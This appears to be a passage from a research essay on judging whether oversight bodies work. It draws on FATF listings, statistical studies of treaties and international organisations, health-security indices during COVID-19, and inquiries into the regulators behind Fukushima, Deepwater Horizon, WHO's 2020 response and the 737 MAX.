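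The strongest response to a bad result is to publish it and name the country. By 2022, FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions with serious weaknesses, and over 60 of them had since made the required changes and left the process. In October 2026 it removed four more from the grey list, including Bulgaria and Monaco, after they completed their action plans and inspectors visited to check, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. FATF also warned Vietnam that its progress was too slow.

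Listing works less well where a government lacks money and skilled staff. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in a speech that 84% of assessed outcomes across the least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF agreed to adapt its assessments for these countries so that they can concentrate on the most useful reforms. An inspector who finds a failing body has to work out whether it is unwilling or unable to do its job, because public shaming won't give it the trained investigators it may lack.

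### Using inspection criteria on a proposal

An assessor can apply the documentary part of these inspections to a body that exists only as a proposal. The accreditation of human rights institutions transfers best, since much of it already rests on legal texts. The draft should answer questions such as these:

- Does a treaty or law create the body, or could one government abolish it by decree?
- Can it demand documents, enter sites and question people without the consent of those it investigates?
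- Who appoints its leaders, for how long, and on what grounds can anyone dismiss them?
- Who sets its budget, and can a government cut it in response to an unwelcome finding?

Much of the evidence on performance is unavailable for a proposed body. It has no record of decisions to show whether it acts against powerful offenders, no junior staff who could tell an interviewer that nobody follows the official procedure, and no emergency team that an observer could watch during an exercise. Hungary's ombudsman lost its A status on evidence of this kind, which did not exist when the office opened.

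Scales designed for working organisations also need changes before they can be used to assess a proposed body. On MOPAN's 2020 scale, a good policy that nobody has yet applied scores at most 1 out of 4 on each element, so even a body with a perfect charter would average 1, or "highly unsatisfactory". The assessor would do better to grade the body's written powers and mark its performance as "not scorable", the label Prabhakar and colleagues use when evidence is missing.

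A government can adopt nearly all the rules FATF recommends and still need major improvements in most of what those rules are meant to achieve. Türkiye has satisfactory laws and institutions in 95% of the areas FATF examined and satisfactory results in 27%. These percentages are not a forecast for a new international body, which may do better or worse than a national system for fighting financial crime. But they are a reason to be cautious about a high grade based only on a body's rules and structure.

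The founders can at least write into the charter that outsiders will inspect the body within two years of its opening, that the inspectors can see its files and interview staff in private, and that they will publish their report without needing the body's approval. An assessor can check for these provisions before the body has hired anyone.

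## Statistical evidence on whether the criteria predict performance

Founders who give a body strong powers, independence and money expect better results. Researchers have tested that expectation on treaties, international organisations, health systems and bank supervisors. Measuring those results is difficult because conditions can improve for other reasons after governments sign a treaty.

### Measuring a treaty's effect

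*Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), by Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz, introduced a score for a regime, meaning a treaty and the institutions that run it. The score compares what happened with what would have happened without the regime and with the collective optimum, which is the best outcome for all the countries taken together.

Score = (actual performance − no-regime outcome) / (collective optimum − no-regime outcome)

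Suppose a group of countries would emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant without a treaty, the optimum is 40 tonnes, and with the treaty they emit 70. The score is (70 − 100)/(40 − 100) = 0.5, so the treaty has achieved half of the possible improvement. A treaty that changes nothing scores 0. Helm and Sprinz applied the method to two treaties on air pollution that crosses European borders. Both treaties had positive effects but fell well short of the optimum.

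Nobody can observe either reference point. Emissions might have fallen anyway because factories closed or switched to cleaner fuel. If the countries would have emitted only 80 tonnes without the treaty, its score drops to 0.25, and at 70 tonnes it drops to zero.

The optimum depends on how much harm the pollution does and how much it costs to prevent. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) explains that Helm and Sprinz estimated the harm indirectly. Another team used a different procedure to find the optimum. A higher estimate of the harm makes the optimum stricter. If the optimum were 10 tonnes instead of 40, the same treaty would score only 0.33.

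Oran Young, a scholar of environmental treaties, debated the method with its defenders. The defenders' closing reply, *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), invited other researchers to suggest improvements. One partial remedy is to calculate the score for several plausible reference points and publish the whole range.

Even an undisputed score would not show whether a body is adequate. A score of 1 means reaching the optimum, which balances harm against the cost of preventing it, so some harm may remain. In the example, the treaty achieves 50% of the worthwhile reduction but removes only 30% of the pollution. It is inadequate if people can tolerate no more than 50 tonnes.

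### Which treaties achieve their aims

The largest statistical test of treaties covers many subjects besides pollution. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for every quantitative study of a treaty's impact. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, according to Steven Hoffman's summary, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. They then pooled 199 estimates from 82 of the studies, covering 53 treaties.

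Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the pooled results showed no measurable benefit. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful record of any treaty studied, including increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade agreement, was associated with lower rates of child labour.

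The study compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with greater effectiveness. Enforcement may still depend on oversight, even if oversight achieves little alone, because a body has to know who is breaking the rules before it can punish them.

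The timing of treaties' effects seems at odds with the finding on enforcement. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from when countries signed a treaty, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from the date it came into force. Yet a body can usually impose a treaty's penalties only once the treaty is in force. The prospect of penalties might change governments' behaviour in advance. Governments might also accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Hoffman and Poirier think negotiation and signing may themselves change what governments regard as normal conduct.

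The size of the negotiating forum may matter too. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not, and treaties from larger forums tended to have smaller effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. However, economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so it is hard to separate the forum's influence from the subject's.

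The method also limits the results, because the pooled figures partly reflect how precisely researchers could measure an effect. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 2 units with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 2, while an effect of 10 units with a standard error of 10 has a Z of only 1. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

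Researchers who used other methods have been more positive about environmental treaties. In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young compared two large projects that relied on experts to judge individual regimes, and concluded that regimes do make a difference. Experts can consider details that a statistical study misses, but they may also credit a treaty with changes that would have happened anyway.

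### Autonomy on paper and in practice

A treaty's design differs from how the organisation that runs it works day to day. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) studied 53 international organisations using performance ratings from the governments of Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. The most detailed ratings covered whether an organisation achieved its goals, controlled its costs and responded to the people and groups it dealt with.

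Lall wanted to know whether organisations perform better when member states leave them alone. Many scholars had argued the reverse, that officials with too much freedom pursue bigger budgets and more influence. He measured autonomy on an index from 0 to 6, with up to one point for each of these features:

- Staff propose new policies.
- Staff draft the budget.
- Staff prepare the agenda for the governing bodies.
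- The governing bodies decide by majority vote, so no single state has a veto.
- Contributions come from donors other than states.
- The organisation earns its own income.

He scored each organisation's autonomy in practice by surveying its head and examining its accounts, and its autonomy on paper by reading its constitution and rules. The table compares the results, after allowing for each organisation's age, number of staff and whether it had offices outside its home country.

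| Result | Autonomy in practice | Autonomy on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant link with performance, in six tests | 5 | 0 |
| Increase in average rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) per extra point of autonomy | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Share of the variation in average ratings that the model explains | 22% | 3% |

The one test in which autonomy in practice did not matter used Denmark's ratings, which covered only 17 organisations. The two kinds of autonomy were only weakly correlated (0.35, not statistically significant). In almost four-fifths of the organisations, the two scores differed even after rounding.

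The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is an example. Under its constitution, the director-general proposes action and drafts the budget, and members take most decisions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the main programmes, and members almost always decide by consensus. "The rules say one thing, but member states do something else," a senior official told Lall. In the 1940s, large food producers vetoed a plan for a global food reserve because they feared lower prices. From 1980, rich countries that disliked the demands of poorer members delayed or withheld their contributions.

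The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) have similar memberships and mandates, and each had about 4,000 full-time staff. On the combined British and Australian ratings of 50 organisations, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average and the FAO the fifth-lowest. An assessor who read only their mandates and staff numbers would have had little reason to expect this difference.

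The study has some weaknesses. The governments that supplied the ratings drew on some of the same surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate. Lall also measured funding differently in his two indexes. His index of practice used the share of income from independent sources, but his index of formal rules recorded only whether such income was allowed. The second measure is cruder, so it is less likely to show a link with performance even if one exists.

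Good performance may also lead to autonomy, because governments may interfere less with an organisation that is doing well. To address this, Lall used the technical complexity of an organisation's work as an indirect measure of autonomy, since governments find it hard to interfere in specialised work. Autonomy was still linked to better performance. But the method works only if complexity has no other effect on performance, and Lall acknowledges that nobody can verify this. One of his measures of complexity was the share of senior managers with relevant qualifications, and well-qualified managers might run an organisation better however much autonomy it has.

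More than three-quarters of the organisations worked in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health. Independence may matter differently for a body that inspects weapons or powerful companies, because those it inspects have more reason to resist. Lall has since extended his data to 54 organisations and evaluations by six donors, but the sample is still small and mostly the same.

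### Active, inactive and dead organisations

Donors have little reason to rate an organisation that has stopped working, so performance ratings can miss the worst failures. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked for such failures among international economic organisations since 1950. About 52% were functioning, around 10% were essentially dead, and the remaining 38% or so were what she calls zombies, which still exist but do little towards their goals.

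Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy autonomously. This agrees with Lall's result on autonomy, although Gray measured activity and Lall measured performance. It also suggests that the quality of staff matters, whereas Lall found no consistent link between the number of staff and performance after allowing for autonomy in practice.

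Over a longer period and across all subjects, a larger share of organisations have disappeared. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. A government that creates a body to manage a risk for a century should therefore ask what would keep that body going.

In a later brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. She distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Change matters when judging a body against its mandate, because some organisations survive by taking on new missions and stop doing their original job. However, activity is a poor measure for some bodies, because an emergency team should have little to do in a quiet year and a committee can meet every month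 without reducing the risk.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Lall and Gray studied organisations that already had a record. Scores given before an emergency are a better test of how well such scores predict performance. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, published just before COVID-19, ranked the United States first among 195 countries, but the United States went on to report more deaths from the disease than any other country.

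Early studies found that preparedness scores did not predict how well countries handled COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider and colleagues, 2020) compared scores from the index and from the Joint External Evaluation, the WHO's voluntary inspection of national preparedness, with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Higher scores were weakly correlated with more deaths, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020) found that the index also failed to predict how well the mostly rich members of the OECD would respond.

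By 2022, most published tests had concluded that the index failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. But reported deaths are a poor measure of a country's performance. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 people per million in a country that detects 90% of these deaths, and 1,500 per million in one that detects 40%. The first country reports 900 deaths per million and the second only 600, so the country with more deaths appears to have done better. A well-prepared country has more laboratories and better records, so it detects a larger share of its deaths.

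Age also distorts the comparison, because COVID-19 was much more dangerous for old people and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for both problems and for differences in income before the pandemic. The table shows how these corrections changed the result, measured 300 days after each country's first reported case.

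| Measure of deaths | Change in death rate for each 10% step up the index | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The link was stronger after 100 days, when each step was associated with a 16% lower death rate. The Joint External Evaluation's detection score had one of the strongest links in the study, with a 27% lower death rate. These results rely on statistical models to estimate uncounted deaths, so they are less certain than results from a direct count would be.

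The correlation between scores and outcomes also depends on when it is measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The virus probably reached well-connected countries first, before their preparations could make much difference. Vaccines may explain part of the later change, since richer countries in the group may have been better at delivering them. Goldschmidt's simple correlations cannot separate the effect of preparedness from that of wealth.

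The two later studies therefore support the index more than the early ones did, but their results differ on how the link changed over time. In the 2024 study it weakened between 100 and 300 days, while Goldschmidt found that it strengthened over a longer period in a smaller group of countries. The question is still open, and researchers now often use excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected without the pandemic. This measure includes deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19, such as those of people who could not get treatment for other illnesses. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 59 countries from 2020 to 2024.

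Even if the corrected figures are right, the benefit is modest. Four 10% steps up the index would be associated with about a third fewer deaths. That would have saved many lives during COVID-19, but a country that needed to remove 90% of the risk from a worse pandemic could not rely on a high score to show that it was ready.

### Bank supervisors and bank failures

A similar test is possible for bank supervisors. The Basel Core Principles are international standards that call for these supervisors to have clear responsibilities, independence, legal powers and adequate resources. The IMF and the World Bank grade how well countries comply, so researchers can check whether countries with good grades have safer banks.

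Asli Demirgüç-Kunt of the World Bank and Enrica Detragiache of the IMF examined more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's safety with a Z-score, though not the kind used in the treaty study. Theirs is the size of the loss that would wipe out a bank's capital, relative to the usual swings in its profits. They found no robust link between safety and compliance, either overall or for separate groups of principles.

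An earlier study by the same two economists and Thierry Tressel was more encouraging about one group of principles. It found that banks had better financial strength ratings from the credit agency Moody's in countries that required them to report regular and accurate data to supervisors and the market. The later result makes the finding risky to rely on, but the finding gives some support to the idea that a supervisor needs good information.

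These results mean that a government cannot assume its banks are safe just because their supervisor has a good grade. They don't show that supervision is useless. A country may improve its supervision because its banks are fragile, which would hide any benefit. There may also be a gap between the rules being graded and actual practice, as FATF found in its own evaluations.

### Easy problems and hard problems

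All these comparisons face a selection problem, because nobody assigns treaties and institutions to problems at random. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised it in 1996, in response to scholars impressed by how often governments comply with treaties. Governments may comply because they have promised little beyond what they would have done anyway.

On the Helm and Sprinz score, a treaty that governments comply with can score lower than one they violate. If emissions would fall from 100 to 60 without a treaty, a treaty that limits them to 60 scores zero even if every government complies. If emissions would stay at 100 without a treaty and the optimum is 40, a treaty that limits them to 70 scores 0.33 when governments miss the limit and emit 80.

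Selection can also make powers look more useful than they are. Suppose governments solve 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whether or not the responsible body has enforcement powers. If they give these powers to the bodies for eight of ten easy problems and two of ten hard ones, the bodies with enforcement powers will succeed in 68% of cases and those without them in 32%. A researcher who ignored how hard the problems were would conclude that enforcement more than doubles the success rate.

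Differences in the difficulty of the problems pose a serious challenge to Hoffman and colleagues' result on enforcement. Governments may accept penalties in trade because they benefit from open markets and can retaliate against a country that cheats. They often reject penalties in arms control and human rights, where distrust is greater or they have more to lose. Bodies that cannot impose penalties would then have poor records partly because they were given the hardest problems.

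Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If governments create strong inspectorates only when a danger is acute, those inspectorates may have worse records than weak bodies with easier risks to manage, just as intensive care units have more deaths than dental clinics. An assessor cannot correct for selection without knowing the direction of the bias.

Selection does not prove that treaties have no effect, either. Jana von Stein argued that one of the IMF's rules mainly screened governments, because those that accepted it were already likely to comply. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract governments that are inclined to comply and constrain them when circumstances change. They accepted that selection bias was a real problem but argued that it explained little of the difference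 between the two sides' results.

### Evidence on mandate, authority, resources and independence

The evidence is much stronger for some criteria than for others. The table lists the findings on each criterion and the main reason to doubt them.

| Criterion | What researchers found | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | No direct test; the FAO and the World Food Programme have similar mandates but very different ratings | One pair of organisations |
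| Authority | Treaties with enforcement did better; oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no clear difference | Governments may accept enforcement mainly for easier problems |
| Resources | Organisations that attract talented staff were more likely to stay active; staff numbers had no consistent link with performance | Nobody compared staff numbers with the size of the task |
| Independence | Autonomy in practice went with better performance, but autonomy on paper did not | Good performance may lead to autonomy |

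The findings on mandate and resources are not a reason for a government to neglect either. Organisations that donors rate usually have a reasonable mandate and at least some staff, so researchers rarely see what happens without them. Researchers can use such statistics to test whether a little more of something helps, but they cannot easily detect a necessary condition that nearly every organisation in the sample already meets.

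Lall's result on independence matters most when assessing proposed bodies. A charter that protects a body's staff from interference may be worth having, but member states can ignore it, as they did at the FAO. Lall found that organisations had more autonomy in practice if they did technically complex work or had close alliances with partners such as charities and companies. An assessor can look for both in a proposal. For a regulator, though, an alliance with the companies it oversees could lead to regulatory capture.

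There is almost no outcome data for catastrophic risks. Researchers can compare how many countries handled COVID-19, but that was only one pandemic, and it was far less deadly than the worst they fear. There has been no nuclear winter in which to compare institutions. Suppose 100 bodies each guard against a separate disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. After ten years, researchers would expect to have one disaster to study, and they could not learn from it which features had protected the other 99.

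Researchers can instead study smaller, more frequent events, such as laboratory accidents and false alarms, and measure how long a body takes to respond to them. Such data may show whether staff can detect a problem and act on it. But an inspectorate that is good at catching careless laboratories may still miss one hiding a weapons programme.

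## Inquiries into bodies that failed

After a disaster, investigators can often find out how a particular body missed a warning by questioning officials and reading their correspondence. A statistical study can't show this, though it can show that one kind of body tends to do worse than another. Four inquiries published between 2011 and 2021 examined very different bodies: Japan's nuclear regulator, the US agency for offshore drilling, the World Health Organization and the US Federal Aviation Administration. For each body, an assessor can ask what mandate, powers, resources and independence it had, which of these the investigators blamed, and what governments changed.

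### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power needed to cool its reactors. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up a commission of inquiry, the first of its kind in the country's constitutional history, according to the International House of Japan (2026). The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant.

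Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Four years before the Fukushima accident, ten foreign experts and IAEA staff spent six days reviewing NISA. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) quotes the standards they applied, which require a regulator to be effectively independent of organisations that promote nuclear technology, to have adequate authority, staff and money, and to have no other responsibility that conflicts with safety.

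The reviewers concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency it was attached to. They based this partly on a law that required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. They merely suggested that future legislation could make NISA's independence clearer.

The reviewers were more worried about how Japan divided responsibility. NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety. A separate organisation with about 460 staff carried out some of the inspections, and a Nuclear Safety Commission with about 110 supervised NISA and checked its licensing work. The reviewers found the responsibilities of these bodies "intertwined" and recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the Commission.

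NISA had a large staff of about 920 people, but it had a problem with expertise. Career officials usually changed jobs every two or three years, often moving to other parts of the economy ministry. NISA recruited its longer-serving specialists in mid-career, mostly from the private sector, including companies that built or ran nuclear plants. The government also planned to cut administrative posts by 5% over five years. The reviewers warned that the cuts and staff rotation could make effective regulation harder.

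The reviewers also recorded that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than those its plants were designed to withstand, because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. In hindsight this was the most important fact in the review, but the reviewers did not include it among the five matters they marked as high priority.

The two investigations nearly contradicted each other on NISA's relations with industry. The reviewers had the impression that NISA directed and overruled the companies instead of listening to them. The parliamentary commission found a typical case of regulatory capture. It reported that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, yet NISA had not made TEPCO address the danger. Both descriptions may be partly right, since a regulator can be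 strict about paperwork but weak on expensive safety measures.

The 2007 review was less likely to discover this. Japan had requested it and set its scope, and much of the evidence came from NISA's own self-assessment. The IAEA described such reviews as a way for regulators to learn from one another, not as inspections or audits. A Japanese regulator quoted in *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) said the 2007 team did raise a problem with inspections, but Japan never acted on it.

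In 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. Four years later, IAEA reviewers concluded that the new body had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). Parliament could move the regulator out of the ministry with one law, but training inspectors takes years. Another IAEA team visited in January and February 2026, and the IAEA sent Japan its report that May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

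### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 while its crew was finishing BP's Macondo well. Eleven people died and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011. *Deep Water* traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but also found serious faults in the agency responsible for regulating offshore drilling, the Minerals Management Service (MMS).

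MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, issued permits, inspected rigs and enforced safety rules. The law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources while protecting people and the environment. The commission found that demand for lease revenue and pressure from the industry often pushed MMS to favour development. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's conclusion that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation in 1982.

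MMS had substantial powers but struggled to use them. Under several administrations it tried to require companies to run a documented safety management system that also covered their contractors. The industry objected, and the requirement came only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also proposed that companies report more data on accidents, but dropped this when the White House budget office sided with the industry's objections to the cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies left many injuries unreported.

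MMS's mandate had not kept up with changes in the industry either. Oil companies increasingly hired specialists to do work that was critical to a well's safety, such as cementing. MMS regulated the oil companies directly but did little to hold the specialists accountable.

The Minerals Management Service's (MMS) budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation stayed flat or fell over 20 years while deepwater production boomed. Bob Graham, co-chairman of the oil spill commission, said that regulators were "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules, according to KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011). ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms says commission* quotes the finding that MMS's senior officials also lacked experience or training in deepwater drilling.

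The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo. In every case a safer alternative was available, and in seven the choice saved time. MMS had approved one of the nine, the plan to set a cement plug in seawater, 3,000 feet below the usual level of the seabed mud. More inspectors might not have caught this mistake unless they knew enough to question the plan.

Regulatory capture need not involve bribery. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that a staff paper for the commission criticised MMS's cosy relationship with the oil industry. Other investigators had found breaches of ethics rules in some MMS offices. But the commission's chief counsel found no evidence that such lapses helped cause the blowout, according to a passage quoted on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. Even an honest inspector who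 cannot follow a technical argument may have to accept the company's word, and an assessor who checked only for gifts and conflicts of interest would miss this problem.

After the spill, the government announced that it would split MMS into three and move revenue collection to another part of the Department of the Interior, according to the department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. The commission thought this did not protect safety officials enough from pressure to increase production. It recommended an independent safety agency inside the department, led by someone with technical training who would serve a fixed term of five or six years.

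It also wanted the oil industry to pay for its own regulation. At the time, inspection fees brought in about $10 million a year, or 3% of the successor agency's budget. Whether industry funding makes a regulator less independent depends largely on who controls the payments. If the law sets a compulsory fee, a company cannot punish a strict inspector by withholding it.

### The World Health Organization in early 2020

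WHO's member states asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19 while the first wave was still spreading. The resulting Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, published *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* in May 2021. WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the panel thought it could have done so on 22 January, when WHO's emergency committee first met. The panel also criticized governments. Many, including some with high preparedness scores, waited through February to see what would happen.

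WHO had a broad mandate that clearly covered pandemics, but it had little authority. It depended on governments to report outbreaks and could not send investigators into a country without permission, so it had to stay on good terms with the governments that held the evidence. The panel recommended that WHO have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to investigate on site at short notice.

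WHO also depended on voluntary donations. Members' mandatory fees covered less than a fifth of its budget, and most of the rest came from donors, who usually earmarked it for particular programmes, so WHO could not freely move it to a new threat. The panel wanted fees to cover two-thirds of the core budget. It also proposed a single seven-year term for the director-general, who would then not need governments' votes for re-election.

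Governments have adopted the financial reforms more readily than the new powers. In 2022 they agreed to raise their fees in stages to half of WHO's core budget, and they approved increases of 20% in 2023 and again in 2025. Amended health regulations, which took effect in September 2025, created a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency. The pandemic agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, contains commitments on prevention and access to vaccines. But neither text lets WHO enter a country without consent, and the agreement states that WHO cannot order lockdowns or change national laws.

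The United States, long WHO's largest government donor, left in January 2026. Higher fees do not help if a major contributor stops paying them, and an alert system has a serious gap if a large country no longer takes part. On the panel's two most important recommendations about authority, WHO is still much closer to where it was in 2020 than to where the panel wanted it to be.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

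Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The final report by staff of the US House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

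Unlike WHO, the FAA had strong powers. It could refuse to certify an aircraft and could ground a whole fleet. It also had no comparable promotional duty, since Congress had removed promoting aviation from its core mission in 1996. Its weakness was that it relied on Boeing for much of the checking. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays and manages them.

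Delegation is practical because the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for its manufacturer. But it puts those people in a difficult position. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the House investigators, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of Boeing's authorised employees also knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and had considered the results catastrophic.

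The FAA's own specialists could not always correct for this. The investigators found that FAA managers had overruled them in Boeing's favour, for example on how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came within five months of the first.

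Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. By September 2025 the FAA was confident enough to let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for new aircraft.

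### Promotion, expertise and the theoretical lists

The table puts the questions to all four bodies.

| Question | NISA | MMS | WHO | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Nuclear safety, within a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Safety, leasing and revenue | Global health, including outbreaks | Aviation safety |
| Powers | Inspection and licensing through the minister | Permits, inspection and safety rules | Alerts and advice, no entry without consent | Certification and grounding |
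| Staff and money | About 350 staff, frequent rotation | Flat or falling budget, too little expertise | Mostly voluntary, earmarked funds | Relied on the manufacturer's staff |
| Independence | Weak | Weak | Limited by members' control of money and access | Weak towards Boeing |
| What the inquiry blamed most | Collusion with industry | Conflicting duties, lack of expertise | Slow alert system, lack of authority | Poor oversight of delegated work |
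| Main change | New regulator outside the ministry | Safety separated from revenue | Higher fees, new level of alert | Stricter control of delegation |

In two of the four cases, promoting an industry conflicted directly with regulating it. All four bodies depended on the parties they supervised. MMS and the FAA relied on companies for technical knowledge, NISA recruited many of its specialists from the private sector, and WHO needed governments for both information and access. Lack of legal power was a central cause of failure only at WHO. The FAA would have scored highly on a test based mostly on formal authority.

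The theoretical lists cover these problems unevenly. None of Fisher and Sandberg's conditions, the New Shape criteria, Gil's framework or Barrett's analysis requires separating promotion from regulation. Gil comes closest, because a body that wants an industry to grow may lack what he calls benevolence. He also counts expertise as part of competence, but a regulator can have access to excellent experts who work for the company it regulates. Fisher and Sandberg's conditions fit Japan better. Officials there failed to recognise the limits of prediction when they assumed that preventive measures were enough, and they left companies to prepare for the worst accidents.

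Practitioners already knew about the two missing requirements. The IAEA's standards called for a regulator to be separate from the promotion of the industry, and to have staff able to evaluate any assessment that consultants carried out for it. NISA's reviewers had the right criteria and still judged it independent enough. They would have learned more by examining a case in which safety and promotion had conflicted. If NISA had never imposed an expensive safety measure against the industry's wishes, its legal duty to put safety first would have been weak evidence of its independence.

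### Hindsight, politics and missing successes

Warnings of a disaster look clearer once investigators know how it happened. Oil companies reported 79 losses of well control in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009. An official in 2009 could have read these as 79 warnings, or as evidence that the industry could contain such accidents. The 2007 review of NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, is valuable because it was written before the Fukushima accident, without hindsight. The reviewers identified the confused responsibilities and the lack of rules for severe accidents, but missed the regulator's deference to industry.

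Inquiries also have political sponsors and practical limits. President Obama appointed the Deepwater Horizon commission to investigate an accident overseen by his own administration. The commission had six months and no power to compel witnesses, and experts were still analysing the failed blowout preventer when it reported. Democratic staff wrote the House report on Boeing, and WHO's director-general convened the panel that examined WHO. The International House of Japan points out that several groups investigated Fukushima, each drawing its own lessons from its own perspective. Findings deserve more weight when inquiries with different sponsors agree on them.

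The hardest problem is that inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out the bodies that succeeded. Suppose 80 of 100 regulators depend on industry for expertise, and 5% fail in both the dependent group and the independent one. Four of the five failures will involve dependent regulators, even though dependence made no difference. To learn whether dependence matters, researchers have to know how common it is among regulators that succeed.

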